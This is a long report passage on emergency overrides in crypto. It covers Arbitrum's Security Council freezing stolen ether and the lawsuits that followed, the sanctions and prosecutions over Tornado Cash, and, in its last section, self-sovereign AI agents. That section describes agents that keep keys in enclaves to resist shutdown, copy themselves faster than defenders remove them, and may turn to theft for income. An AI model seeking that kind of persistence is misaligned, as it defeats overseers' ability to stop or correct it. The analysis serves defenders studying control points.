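Many people who replied on the forum thanked the council. One user called the Security Council "a feature WE ALL KNOW ABOUT", though Travers Smith suspects that many users did not know, because they think of a layer-2 network as infrastructure, much like Ethereum. Robby Greenfield, replying to *Security Council Emergency Action*, called the freeze the right decision but observed that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that uses the Inbox. He asked what would stop the council from adding the function again for some other purpose. Another user disagreed and praised the council for acting within a narrow scope.

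The other user had a point about how the council used its power, since the transaction affected only one account. But Greenfield was right about the power itself, because the same nine signatures could have moved anyone's ether, and nothing in the contracts limits the council to undoing thefts. The restraint came from the members, who are publicly known and face elections. Several users therefore asked for written rules on when the council may act and who may ask it to.

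Greenfield also described a danger of having nobody who can act quickly. He wrote that Aave's procedures were too slow to change its lending terms after the theft, while about $8 billion on Aave was at risk from knock-on losses.

### Other people claim the money

The council had frozen the ether but left Arbitrum's voters to decide who should get it. Aave Labs, Kelp, LayerZero and two other organisations proposed releasing it to help cover the losses from the theft. They were also collecting contributions for a relief fund, which had more than $300 million by the end of April.

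Then a different group of victims sought the ether. LayerZero's early findings had linked the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. In three earlier cases, American courts had awarded families damages against North Korea, which had not paid. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reports that the families' lawyer, Charles Gerstein, served the Arbitrum DAO with legal papers on 1 May by posting them on its forum. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, the discussion thread about the proposed release, wrote that a federal court in New York had authorised him to serve a restraining notice, which forbade the DAO to hand over the ether, and three writs of execution, which ordered its seizure towards payment of the damages.

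The families argued that ether stolen by North Korea was North Korean property, which they could collect. CoinTurk's *Arbitrum DAO, mahkeme kararıyla 71 milyon dolarlık ETH'yi Aave'ye taşıyacak* reports that their unpaid awards totalled $877 million. Aave asked the court to lift the notice, arguing that a thief does not own what he steals and that the case for North Korea's involvement rested largely on internet rumours. The first argument seems stronger. The second fits poorly with the council's statement that law enforcement had told it who the thieves were.

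Judge Margaret Garnett changed the notice to let the DAO send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave if the DAO's members approved the transfer in a binding vote. She also ruled that nobody who took part in the transfer would be violating the notice. The court did not decide who owned the ether, though. The families kept their claim, and Aave has to hand over the money if they win.

The commentator PaperImperium blamed the council for this, saying that the freeze had given the families' lawyers a large pile of assets to seize (ForkLog, 2026). The freeze did make the lawsuit possible, as the families could hardly have collected anything from the thieves' own account. But without the freeze, Kelp's users would have had no practical claim to this ether either.

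The dispute shows how an override can give a court new influence. The judge could not move ether out of the thieves' account. Once an organisation with a forum, known officers and American business partners controlled the ether, her orders affected what happened to it.

The English High Court had already gone further in a case over the Wormhole bridge, from which thieves took about $320 million in February 2022. The thieves put some of the proceeds into contracts run through an application called Oasis, and the court ordered the company behind Oasis to use a known flaw in those contracts to move the assets out without the thieves' private key. Travers Smith stresses that the company had not intended to have this power, whereas Arbitrum's council has it by design. Courts may therefore find it easier to give orders to people in the council's position. Travers Smith also warns that a council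 which acts before any court has ruled may take money from the wrong person, who could sue.

Arbitrum's voters soon had another case to decide. The exchange Binance suffered a theft on 29 October 2026 and, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*, obtained a worldwide freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by early December, holders of 160.6 million ARB had voted to give Binance the ether and ARB frozen on Arbitrum after the theft, exceeding the 150 million needed for the vote to count. The users who wanted written rules in April had expected the power to be useful again, which happened about six months later.

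### Why three quarters of the money was out of reach

| | The DAO, 2016 | Arbitrum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act | The operators of Ethereum's computers | Any nine of twelve council members |
| What they did | Changed the network's software to move the money at one block | Changed one contract for the length of one transaction |
| Time from theft to override | 33 days | Less than three days |
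| Share of the stolen money | Nearly all returned, on the changed network | About 24% frozen |
| Effect on other people | A split into two networks, with years of problems | No interruption, but proof that the council can move anyone's ether |

The 2016 override recovered far more than the 2026 one, even though it was slower. The DAO's code locked the stolen ether while people argued about what to do. Nothing stopped the thieves in 2026 from moving what they stole, but they happened to leave 30,766 ether on Arbitrum from the weekend until Monday night. If the council had needed five weeks, or even one, it would probably have found the account empty.

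The 24% is the frozen ether as a share of the face value of the stolen rsETH. The thieves used those tokens to borrow about $236 million of ether, and the council froze 30% of that. By either measure, most of the money escaped. The security firm Cyvers, cited in Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026), saw about $175 million go into two new wallets and then through services that hide where money comes from. The transfers picked up shortly after the freeze. The news may have hurried the thieves, although they had good reason to move the money anyway.

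The council could not stop these transfers because it has power only over Arbitrum. Most of the remaining money was apparently on Ethereum itself, which has no such council. The money was in ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it, as Tether could have done with USDT. The only option left was a fork like the one in 2016, which would have required persuading the operators of a much larger network while the thieves were already moving the money.

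Giving Ethereum a council too would carry the risk that thieves could gain control of its powers, as happened in another theft that month. Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, had its own Security Council with administrative powers over its contracts. According to Travers Smith, thieves posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries and deposited over $1 million of their own money to win trust. They then obtained transactions that council members had signed in advance, which worked like a blank cheque. Drift had no waiting period either. On 1 April, the thieves used the council's powers to make Drift accept a worthless token as collateral and to remove the limits on withdrawals, then took about $285 million in twelve minutes.

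## Tornado Cash: a government against a program nobody could change

The Kelp thieves passed much of their ether through mixers, services that hide where money comes from. Tornado Cash, which began on Ethereum in 2019, is one of the most widely used. Its core contracts have no council, upgrade key or pause function, so the US government had nobody it could order to switch them off. In August 2022, the government put the program itself under sanctions. American and Dutch prosecutors also charged three of its developers.

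### How Tornado Cash hides a payment

Ethereum's record is public. Anyone who knows a person's address, perhaps from splitting a restaurant bill, can see what the address holds and every payment it has made or received. Tornado Cash breaks the visible link between sender and receiver by pooling deposits of the same size. Its ether pools accept exactly 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, because an unusual sum would be easy to recognise when it came out again. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe the steps:

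1. The user's software picks a secret number and calculates a code from it that does not give the secret away. The user sends 1 ether to the pool with this code, and the contract adds the code to a public list.
2. Later, the software produces a mathematical proof that the user knows the secret behind one of the codes on the list and has not yet withdrawn the money. The proof does not reveal which code it is.
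3. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to whatever address the user has chosen.

If a thousand people have each left 1 ether in the pool, a withdrawal could belong to any of them, whereas a lone depositor gets no privacy. Each honest user therefore makes the pool more useful to both thieves and other honest users.

A new address has no ether to pay the network's fee for a withdrawal, and sending it some from a known account could reveal its owner. Users can instead have a "relayer" submit the withdrawal, pay the fee and keep a small cut, such as 0.02 ether out of 1. The relayer sees only the proof and cannot tell who made the deposit.

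### The parts that people still ran

In 2020 the developers irrevocably gave up control of the pools. They also published the website's code. After that, nobody could alter how the pools worked without changing Ethereum itself, according to *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. But people still ran other parts of the service.

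| Part | Who ran it after 2020 | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Nobody | Nothing |
| Main website | The developers | Take it down or add checks on users |
| Relayers | Operators who charged a fee | Refuse a customer, who could still withdraw without a relayer |
| Votes | Holders of a token called TORN, first given out in February 2021 | Change other parts of the service, but not the pools |

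In May 2023 an attacker gained full control of the voting, and the price of TORN immediately fell 40%. The attacker took a fairly small number of tokens and then gave up control. Controlling every vote did not give the attacker access to the money in the pools.

### The sanctions and the fall in use

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, which barred Americans and anyone in the United States from dealing with it. The entry covered the website and the addresses of the pools and the relayer service. OFAC had always listed countries, businesses, groups and people. This was the first time it had listed a smart contract that holds money without anyone having custody of it.

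According to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*, the Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including at least $455 million stolen on behalf of North Korea. The $7 billion figure is doubtful and may include lawful deposits, since US prosecutors later alleged that one of the developers had helped criminals hide over $1 billion.

Use of the service fell at once, and TORN lost about 60% of its value within days. Brownworth and colleagues counted an average of 1,184 deposits and 1,093 withdrawals a week in the ether pools before the sanctions, and 307 and 341 from then until December 2023, a combined drop of 72%. Cristodaro and colleagues, who followed Tornado Cash on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon until June 2025, report that activity on all three fell by more than 90% within a month. Both findings could be right, since the first compares averages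 over long periods and the second describes the first month.

The two studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which largely determines how well the service hides a payment. Brownworth and colleagues found that people withdrew heavily at first but deposits then built up again. By the end of 2023, every pool except the largest, which takes 100 ether at a time, was near or above its earlier peaks. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking.

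The New York Fed's account seems closer to the truth. Cristodaro and colleagues' table of deposits and withdrawals implies that the pools still held about 148,000 ether in June 2025, down about a quarter or somewhat more from the peak of 200,000 or more that they report. The table also conflicts with their statement that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. That rate would have produced over half a million deposits by August 2022, but the table lists only about 202,000 up to June 2025.

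Both studies found that far fewer people used Tornado Cash, even though the pools worked as before. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving its addresses. Major wallet programs disabled access or displayed warnings. Companies that connect wallets to the network refused to pass on Tornado Cash transactions. Use fell almost as far on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which depend less on American companies, as it did on Ethereum. This may be because people use the same wallet programs on all three networks.

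Neither study shows how much of the lost business was criminal. Cristodaro and colleagues point out that they could not see where users went instead and had no similar mixer without sanctions to compare with Tornado Cash.

### Why refusing a transaction only delays it

The sanctions also raised the question of whether the people who run Ethereum would stop processing Tornado Cash transactions. Since September 2022, a randomly chosen validator has proposed each new Ethereum block, about every twelve seconds. Most validators get their blocks from specialists called builders. Builders choose the transactions and offer the finished block, along with a payment, through intermediaries called relays (unrelated to Tornado Cash's relayers). The validator normally picks an offer without seeing the transactions inside.

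A builder can leave out Tornado Cash transactions, a relay can reject blocks that contain them, and a validator can deal only with builders and relays that do so. An early count in The Block's *At least 23% of Ethereum blocks are complying with US sanctions* found that only one relay, run by the company Flashbots, was filtering transactions. That relay carried nearly 80% of blocks in late 2022, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of the trade in blocks. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* reports that the share of blocks complying with the sanctions fell from around 80% in November 2022 to 27%. These percentages mostly reflect the market share of relays that filtered. They include many blocks for which no Tornado Cash transaction was waiting, since Brownworth and colleagues' figures imply that only about 1% of blocks contained one.

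When some builders refuse a transaction, it waits for a block from one that doesn't. If a share $r$ of blocks comes from people who refuse, and each block is an independent draw, then

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{12 \text{ seconds}}{1-r}$$

If 80% of block producers refuse to include a Tornado Cash transaction, it waits one minute on average. If 99% refuse, the average wait rises to twenty minutes, but the transaction still goes through unless all of them refuse.

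A transaction left out of one block can still go into the next. To keep Tornado Cash off Ethereum, a large enough group of validators would have to reject other people's blocks that contained its transactions, which would risk a fork. Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt to do this. The builders who refused Tornado Cash transactions made separate decisions about their own blocks, unlike the Sui validators who acted together to trap the money stolen from Cetus.

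Refusal became much more common in August 2023, after a US court ruled that the sanctions could apply to smart contracts. Several large builders had regularly included Tornado Cash transactions for months, but by the end of August, the builders of 89% of blocks had stopped. From then until early December, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions handled by the twelve builders in the study went through one of them, Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks.

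Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, and depending on one company does look precarious. But even with 89% censorship, the average wait is under two minutes. If Titan had also stopped including the transactions, smaller builders could have included them, as could any validator who assembled a block without a builder's help. The wait might have grown to hours, but shutting the transactions out completely would have required all of these builders and validators to refuse them.

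The two largest validators, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. These blocks paid 15 to 23% less in fees than others. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a summary by two of the study's authors, infers that large validators value resistance to censorship for its own sake. The evidence for this is weak because the study compared the fees of different blocks, not rival offers for the same slot. Validators with no opinion about sanctions could have produced the same pattern if their software always took the highest offer.

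Ethereum's developers are planning a mechanism called FOCIL, which lets other validators list transactions that the next block must include. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) estimates that under FOCIL, somebody could still keep a typical transaction out for two minutes by paying about €15 in bribes. At that rate, holding back one transaction for a day would cost about €11,000. The paper proposes a design that would raise the two-minute cost to €141.

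### Can a government block something that nobody owns?

Six Tornado Cash users sued soon after the sanctions began. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that their case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, depended on the meaning of "property". OFAC relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block property, and the users argued that the unchangeable contracts were not property. The district court ruled against them in August 2023, and its ruling made many builders stop.

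The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. As Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* explains, the district court had deferred to OFAC's own definition of property. The Supreme Court had since ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to agencies in this way, so the appeals court interpreted the word independently and decided that property must be capable of being owned.

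An owner can control a thing and keep other people from using it. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that nobody could do either with the pools, because the developers had irrevocably removed everyone's control over them. The court added that the pools would not count as property even under OFAC's definition, which includes contracts and services. BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) reports the court's view that an unchangeable smart contract, despite its name, is neither a contract nor a service.

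The ruling awkwardly puts the work of developers who give up all control further out of the law's reach than the work of those who keep some. But the court was interpreting a statute, which Congress can amend. The court's reading also fits the purpose of sanctions fairly well. Sanctions on a company press its owners to change what the company does, but the pools had no owner who could change anything, so the pressure fell on users and the businesses that served them.

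The ruling is also narrow. BCLP notes that many organisations that run decentralised networks keep some control over their services, and the court's reasoning would probably not protect those services. Arbitrum's contracts are an example, since nine people can replace the instructions in them.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, after more than two and a half years. Cristodaro and colleagues found that its use had not recovered by June. Three months is a short time to judge, and the upcoming trial of one of the developers may still have deterred users.

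### The cases against Alexey Pertsev and Roman Storm

Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian developer living in Amsterdam, in the month the sanctions began. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that a Dutch court convicted him in May 2024 of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The court also ordered the seizure of his Porsche and €1.9 million in cryptocurrency.

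The Dutch judge said Tornado Cash was, by its nature and design, "a tool intended for criminals". The court found Pertsev guilty because the service did nothing to hinder people who wanted to launder money, according to CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Developer Alexey Pertsev Appeals Guilty Verdict* (2024). He appealed within days. In July, CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Co-Founder Alexey Pertsev Denied Bail by Dutch Court* (2024) reported that a court had refused to release him while he prepared the appeal. No decision on the appeal appears to have been made public.

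In August 2023 US authorities charged the other two co-founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, but arrested only Storm. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* sets out the three charges against him. The first, conspiracy to launder money, alleged that he knowingly helped criminals conceal stolen cryptocurrency, including hundreds of millions of dollars from the Ronin theft. The second was conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The third was conspiracy to violate sanctions, because he allegedly kept operating Tornado Cash after August 2022. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the second charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two.

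Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence. His lawyers rely on a Supreme Court decision of March 2026, which held that an internet provider is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely for knowing about it. The prosecutors reply that Storm did much more than know, because he deployed, maintained and updated Tornado Cash and collected millions in fees. Bitcoinist's *Tornado Cash Legal Fight* quotes their claim that he introduced controls to distract law enforcement and himself described them as "easy to bypass".

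At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Failla asked whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime in itself, and the prosecutor said it was not. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that could be a crime, and she told him he had been better off before he started talking. She also warned both sides not to read too much into her questions.

Failla had not ruled by August 2026. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash* reports that she has scheduled a second trial on the two undecided charges for 26 April 2027. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

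The prosecution has continued, although Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said after the verdict that writing code without malicious intent is not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges over truly decentralised services that only automate transactions between their users. Crypto Valley Journal sees a direct contradiction between his statements and the continued prosecution. There is some tension, but Storm had already been charged, and prosecutors say he ran a business as well as writing code.

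### Reaching the authors instead of the code

The two cases only partly support the conclusion that a state can always go after the developers of a program it cannot stop. Both governments arrested and convicted a developer, but by then Pertsev and Storm had long since given up control of the pools and could not have shut them down. People were still making transactions through the Ethereum pools in 2025, in the low hundreds a week by Cristodaro and colleagues' count.

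US prosecutors have had the most success when targeting what Storm continued to run. His only conviction so far is for operating a business, and the government says that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime. The American case would have been much weaker if the developers had published the contracts and done nothing more, with no website, updates or fees. The Dutch court came closer to punishing Pertsev for writing the software, because it treated the design itself as evidence of guilt. His appeal is therefore important for other programmers.

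Prosecutors also have to find the right person. In September 2026, another federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated an older mixer called Bitcoin Fog. The disputes in that case included whether the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Tornado Cash's developers had worked more openly. Somebody who publishes a similar program anonymously, or from a country that won't extradite them, may never face a court.

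A prosecution may still discourage other people from writing such programs, or persuade them to keep enough control to respond to an order, but it has no effect on a program that is already running.

### Laundering and financial privacy

The case for the sanctions begins with Lazarus, the North Korean hackers behind the Ronin theft, who sent part of the stolen money through Tornado Cash. The Treasury could not act against their deposits alone. It could list the address they deposited from, but the money came out at new addresses that nobody could link to the old one. No company could freeze the money on request, the way Tether can freeze USDT.

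Deterring honest users also makes laundering harder for thieves, because they have fewer deposits to hide among. This matters most for large sums. Someone with 100,000 ether to launder needs a thousand deposits in the largest pool, but a million in the smallest. The largest pool was the one that had not recovered by the end of 2023, and Brownworth and colleagues estimate that weekly deposits into it fell by about 16,300 ether. The sanctions may therefore have hurt large-scale launderers more than the overall number of transactions suggests.

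The case against the sanctions starts with privacy, because Ethereum makes every payment public. Someone who takes their salary in ether shows their employer what they spend it on, and someone who donates to a cause reveals the donation to every earlier contact who knows their address. People have good reasons to want the privacy that a bank account gives them by default. The sanctions applied to everyone who used Tornado Cash for that privacy, including Americans who already had lawful money in its pools and now needed a licence from OFAC to withdraw it.

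The prosecutions also worry programmers. In Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute objects that once enough criminals use a tool, prosecutors can recast its author's lawful work as illegitimate. Storm's lawyers argue that the government's theory would make it a crime to publish decentralised software, which would violate the constitutional right to free speech. At the April hearing, one prosecutor implied that people could be liable merely because their money had mixed with criminals' money in the pools.

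Nobody has measured how many criminals the sanctions stopped, though much depends on it. The Kelp thieves still hid a large part of their takings in 2026. But a mixer with fewer users hides less, so even if the sanctions did not stop thieves, they probably made laundering slower or riskier for some. The free speech argument is strongest for someone who only publishes code and weaker for someone who also takes fees from a service he knows thieves are using.

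Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that future mixers could reject deposits from addresses linked to stolen money while still protecting everyone else's privacy. This would depend on investigators identifying the thieves' addresses before they made a deposit, and on somebody maintaining the list honestly. The check would also have to be part of the contract, because a person can easily bypass a check on the website by sending money straight to the pool. Nobody can now add such a check to Tornado Cash's pools.

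## AI agents that hold their own keys

Nobody can change Tornado Cash's pools, which can only do what they were originally programmed to do. Since 2024, some developers have tried to give AI agents similar protection from interference. Such an agent holds the private key to its own wallet, so it can receive and spend money and, in some designs, pay for the computers it runs on.

In *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed eight people who had worked with such agents. The interviewees' main motive was to have something they could trust more than people. Someone who buys a token from a human-run project risks the founders selling their own tokens and vanishing. One developer thought an agent with its own keys would not do this. But the arrangement removes the person a court or a worried user would normally ask to step in.

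### Truth Terminal, Freysa and Spore.fun

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey created as a performance art experiment. It began posting on Twitter in June 2024, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin at its request. Supporters then launched a token called GOAT, which the chatbot promoted. GOAT's total value briefly reached $1 billion. The chatbot owned only a small part of this, which Marino and Juels (2026) put at over $1 million in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*.

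Hu and colleagues write that Truth Terminal managed its wallet independently, but they also report that Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold its assets, with trustees to guide it. He could hardly have planned this without some access to the money, so the agent probably did not control its key alone. Hu and Rong point out that Twitter could also have suspended the agent's account, which would have cut it off from the audience that made its tokens valuable.

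Freysa was a game in which an agent controlled a prize, reportedly about $50,000, and players tried to talk it into paying out. According to Hu and Rong, people could not override its decisions except by persuading it. They do not say who held the keys or where the model ran, but whoever ran it could presumably have stopped it from answering. That would have kept the prize from the players without returning the money to anyone.

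Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is a population of agents. Each one starts by issuing a token on the Solana blockchain, uses the proceeds to pay for its operation and can create new agents. The agents keep their keys in enclaves on Phala Network, which runs programs on independently owned computers. Hu and Rong call this a nearly extreme case of resistance to override, because even the developers cannot end an agent or read its keys once it is running.

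In the earlier interviews, one of the developers gave Hu and colleagues a different account. He said Spore.fun has a kill switch that makes the server stop running an agent if the total value of its token falls for two weeks. Both accounts could be true if the switch is automatic and the developers cannot trigger it themselves. But then anyone who can keep the token's price falling for two weeks can shut down the agent. The switch also responds to price rather than harm, so an agent that defrauded people profitably would keep running.

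| | Truth Terminal | Freysa | Spore.fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the keys | The agent, but its creator probably had access | Hu and Rong do not say | The agents, inside enclaves |
| Where the model ran | Hu and Rong do not say | Hu and Rong do not say | Phala's network of privately owned machines |
| Money | $50,000 in Bitcoin, and tokens worth over $1 million | A prize of about $50,000 | Each agent's income from its own token |
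| What people could still stop | Its Twitter account, and probably its spending | Probably the model's answers | Any one machine; an agent whose token kept falling |
| Last reported state | In the news in October 2025 | A past experiment in Hu and Rong's account | Described in 2026 as running |

The evidence for the last row is thin. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2025 BBC article whose headline describes Truth Terminal as "fighting to become a person". *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun in the present tense and mentions that some of its agents survived while others died out.

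### What an enclave guarantees

The administrator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory, including any private keys. An agent on such a server therefore keeps its money only as long as the administrator chooses not to take it. Running the agent directly on a blockchain would not help, because its data would be public and every validator would have to repeat the huge calculations behind each answer.

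An enclave offers a way around this, and it is now fast enough for AI models. Allen and colleagues report that using one with Nvidia's chips slows a small language model by less than 7% and a larger one by almost nothing. They describe two guarantees:

- Isolation means that the machine's operating system and administrator cannot read or alter what happens inside the enclave.
- Remote attestation lets people elsewhere check which program is running there. The processor signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program's code, and anyone who has the code can check that the fingerprints match.

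An agent can therefore create its private key inside the enclave, and outsiders can check that the program has no function for revealing it.

Neither guarantee keeps the agent running, since the host can still switch off the machine. But reversing what the agent did would need the key. If no other machine has a copy, switching off the machine also means that nobody can move the agent's money or return what it stole.

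The host may also be able to break in. Enclaves in modern servers are meant to keep out hostile software, but their designers gave up some protection against physical tampering so that the enclaves could handle more memory. An attack called TEE.Fail exploits this by intercepting data on its way to memory. Allen and colleagues conclude that users have to trust the cloud company to guard its hardware. This is awkward for a network like Phala, where the machines belong to many independent owners. Spreading an agent over more owners makes it harder to switch off but gives more people a chance to get at its keys.

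Users also have to trust the manufacturer. Hu and Rong say that manufacturers cannot remotely access the enclaves they make. Allen and colleagues are less confident, because nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer that works with a spy agency from issuing a valid attestation for a fake enclave. The manufacturer and the agency could then add the fake enclave to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing, though they could not necessarily read enclaves that were already running. Manufacturers also make mistakes. A flaw known as ÆPIC Leak let attackers extract secrets from enclaves and forge attestations using only software.

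A perfect enclave would still leave an agent open to manipulation through what it reads. People misled a Spore.fun agent by filling its Twitter feed with posts about a token until it treated the token as its own. Attestation would have correctly shown that the right program was running throughout.

### Four levels of independence

An agent that keeps its key in an enclave still needs money and a machine to run on. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues defined a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that persists by obtaining and managing the resources it needs, and that plans and acts online without a person's continuing involvement. They list four properties of such an agent: it works without real-time supervision, covers its own costs, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts when conditions change. An agent gains these properties over four levels.

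| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a person provides | End the program or withdraw its access |
| 2 | Hold money and cover its own costs | Shut down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself elsewhere and pass on its keys and memory | Remove copies faster than new ones start |
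| 4 | Change its own methods and code when platforms or markets change | The same, against an agent that adapts to each measure |

Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but they consider one possible in the near term. Existing agents do not reach the levels in order. Spore.fun's agents can create others (level 3), but many of them may never have a dependable income (level 2). Most such agents depend on a single source of money, usually a novelty token, and one change in a platform's rules can cut it off.

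The first threshold, between levels 1 and 2, is that an agent's expected revenue covers its running costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The costs are, in order, running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating work that failed. Both sides of the formula cover the same period, such as a week.

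An agent with savings can keep running for years below this threshold. The AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. If that were the only cost, Andreessen's $50,000 would keep an agent running for more than five years without any income. Defenders therefore cannot count on an unprofitable agent to stop running soon, especially if admirers send it money.

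Hu and Fangting write that an agent on a blockchain stops only when it runs out of money, and that anyone can revive it decades later by topping up its wallet. Their paper is design fiction built around an imaginary technical standard from 2035, so it is not evidence of what real agents do. The claim is plausible for a smart contract, which stays on the blockchain whether or not anyone pays to use it. But an AI model needs a machine to run on, and machine owners who are no longer paid have little reason to preserve an agent's memory and keys.

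### Whether agents can earn a living

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects, such as architectural designs and video games, to a professional standard. When it came out in October 2025, a leading agent succeeded on only 2.5% of them. That score is a year old and a poor guide to what agents can do now. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. However, progress on METR's tasks does not show that a client would pay for an agent's architectural drawings.

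A high score would not settle the question either, because an agent can finish a job and still lose money on it. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive test measures both revenue and costs. They cite one developer's claim that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or ten cents a post. That income would just about cover a machine that costs a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. But one week of self-reported income is weak evidence, and a website can easily stop paying for machine-written posts.

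Truth Terminal became rich from a wealthy supporter's money and speculation in a token, not from paid work of this kind. Few later agents are likely to attract as much attention as the first.

Crime is a more worrying source of income. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may find that illegal work pays better, even if its developer never intended this. Allen and colleagues mention a system of AI agents that designed attacks that would have taken more than $4.6 million from a test set of smart contracts. One per cent of that sum would pay for a dollar-an-hour machine for five years, so a single successful theft might be enough to sustain an agent with no steady income.

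### Removing copies faster than they start

The second threshold of Qu and colleagues concerns copies. An agent's copies can persist as a group, even though defenders keep shutting down individual ones, if new copies start faster than defenders remove old ones:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Sality's defenders face a similar race between cleaning and copying. If both rates stay constant, the number of copies after $t$ days is

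$$N(t) = N(0)\, e^{(\lambda_{\text{spawn}} - \lambda_{\text{takedown}})\,t}$$

Suppose each copy starts 0.10 new ones a day, which is one every ten days. Defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.125 a day, so the average copy lasts eight days. It then starts only 0.8 others before it is gone, and the population shrinks. The number of copies halves in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.125 - 0.10} \approx 28 \text{ days}$$

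Starting from 1,000 copies, the defenders would need about nine months to get down to one. If they slowed down even slightly, so that the average copy lasted eleven days, the number of copies would grow.

| Situation | New copies per copy per day | Removal rate per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.10 | 0.125 | Halves in 28 days |
| Defenders slow down | 0.10 | 0.09 | Doubles in 69 days |
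| Frozen funds halve the copying | 0.05 | 0.125 | Halves in 9 days |
| Frozen funds end the copying | 0 | 0.125 | Halves in 5.5 days |
| As above, and unpaid hosts shut down more copies | 0 | 0.225 | Halves in 3 days |

The assumption of constant rates is doubtful. A removal rate of 0.125 means defenders remove ten times as many copies when there are ten times as many, but a real team may be able to handle only a certain number a day. Suppose it can remove 125. Against 1,000 copies, which start 100 new ones a day, the team would finish in about 16 days. Against 2,000 copies, which start 200 a day, the number of copies would keep growing. The tipping point is 1,250 copies, so a short delay at the beginning could determine whether the team succeeds.

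The last copies may also be the hardest to remove, because hosts that respond quickly to complaints will shut theirs down first. The remaining copies will be on machines whose owners ignore complaints or cannot be found.

The table also shows why money is a useful control point. Unlike a botnet, which uses other people's computers without paying, a self-sovereign agent has to pay for hosting. Freezing its funds can slow its copying and, once the bills are due, speed up the removal of existing copies. Defenders would lose this advantage against an agent that broke into computers instead of renting them.

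Whether anyone can freeze an agent's funds depends on what it holds. According to Allen and colleagues, payment systems designed for agents rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, which are tokens such as USDT that are meant to keep a steady value. The main stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin or ether in this way, so an agent could keep its savings in those and buy stablecoins only when it needs to pay a bill.

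How easily people can intervene also depends on whether an agent's copies share a wallet. If they do, a single freeze affects them all, and the developer who set up the wallet can withdraw the funds. If each copy has its own, defenders have to find the wallets one by one. Qu and colleagues expect the first such agents to share a wallet with their developer, or to pay the developer a portion of their surplus, because developers want to profit from them. Defenders may therefore face the easier case first, though someone who releases agents as an experiment or to cause harm could choose separate wallets from the start.

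### Whether models can copy themselves

Allen and colleagues summarise two sets of tests. In the first, Pan and colleagues found that existing models could create a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. Switching off that machine ends both the original and the copy, which limits the risk.

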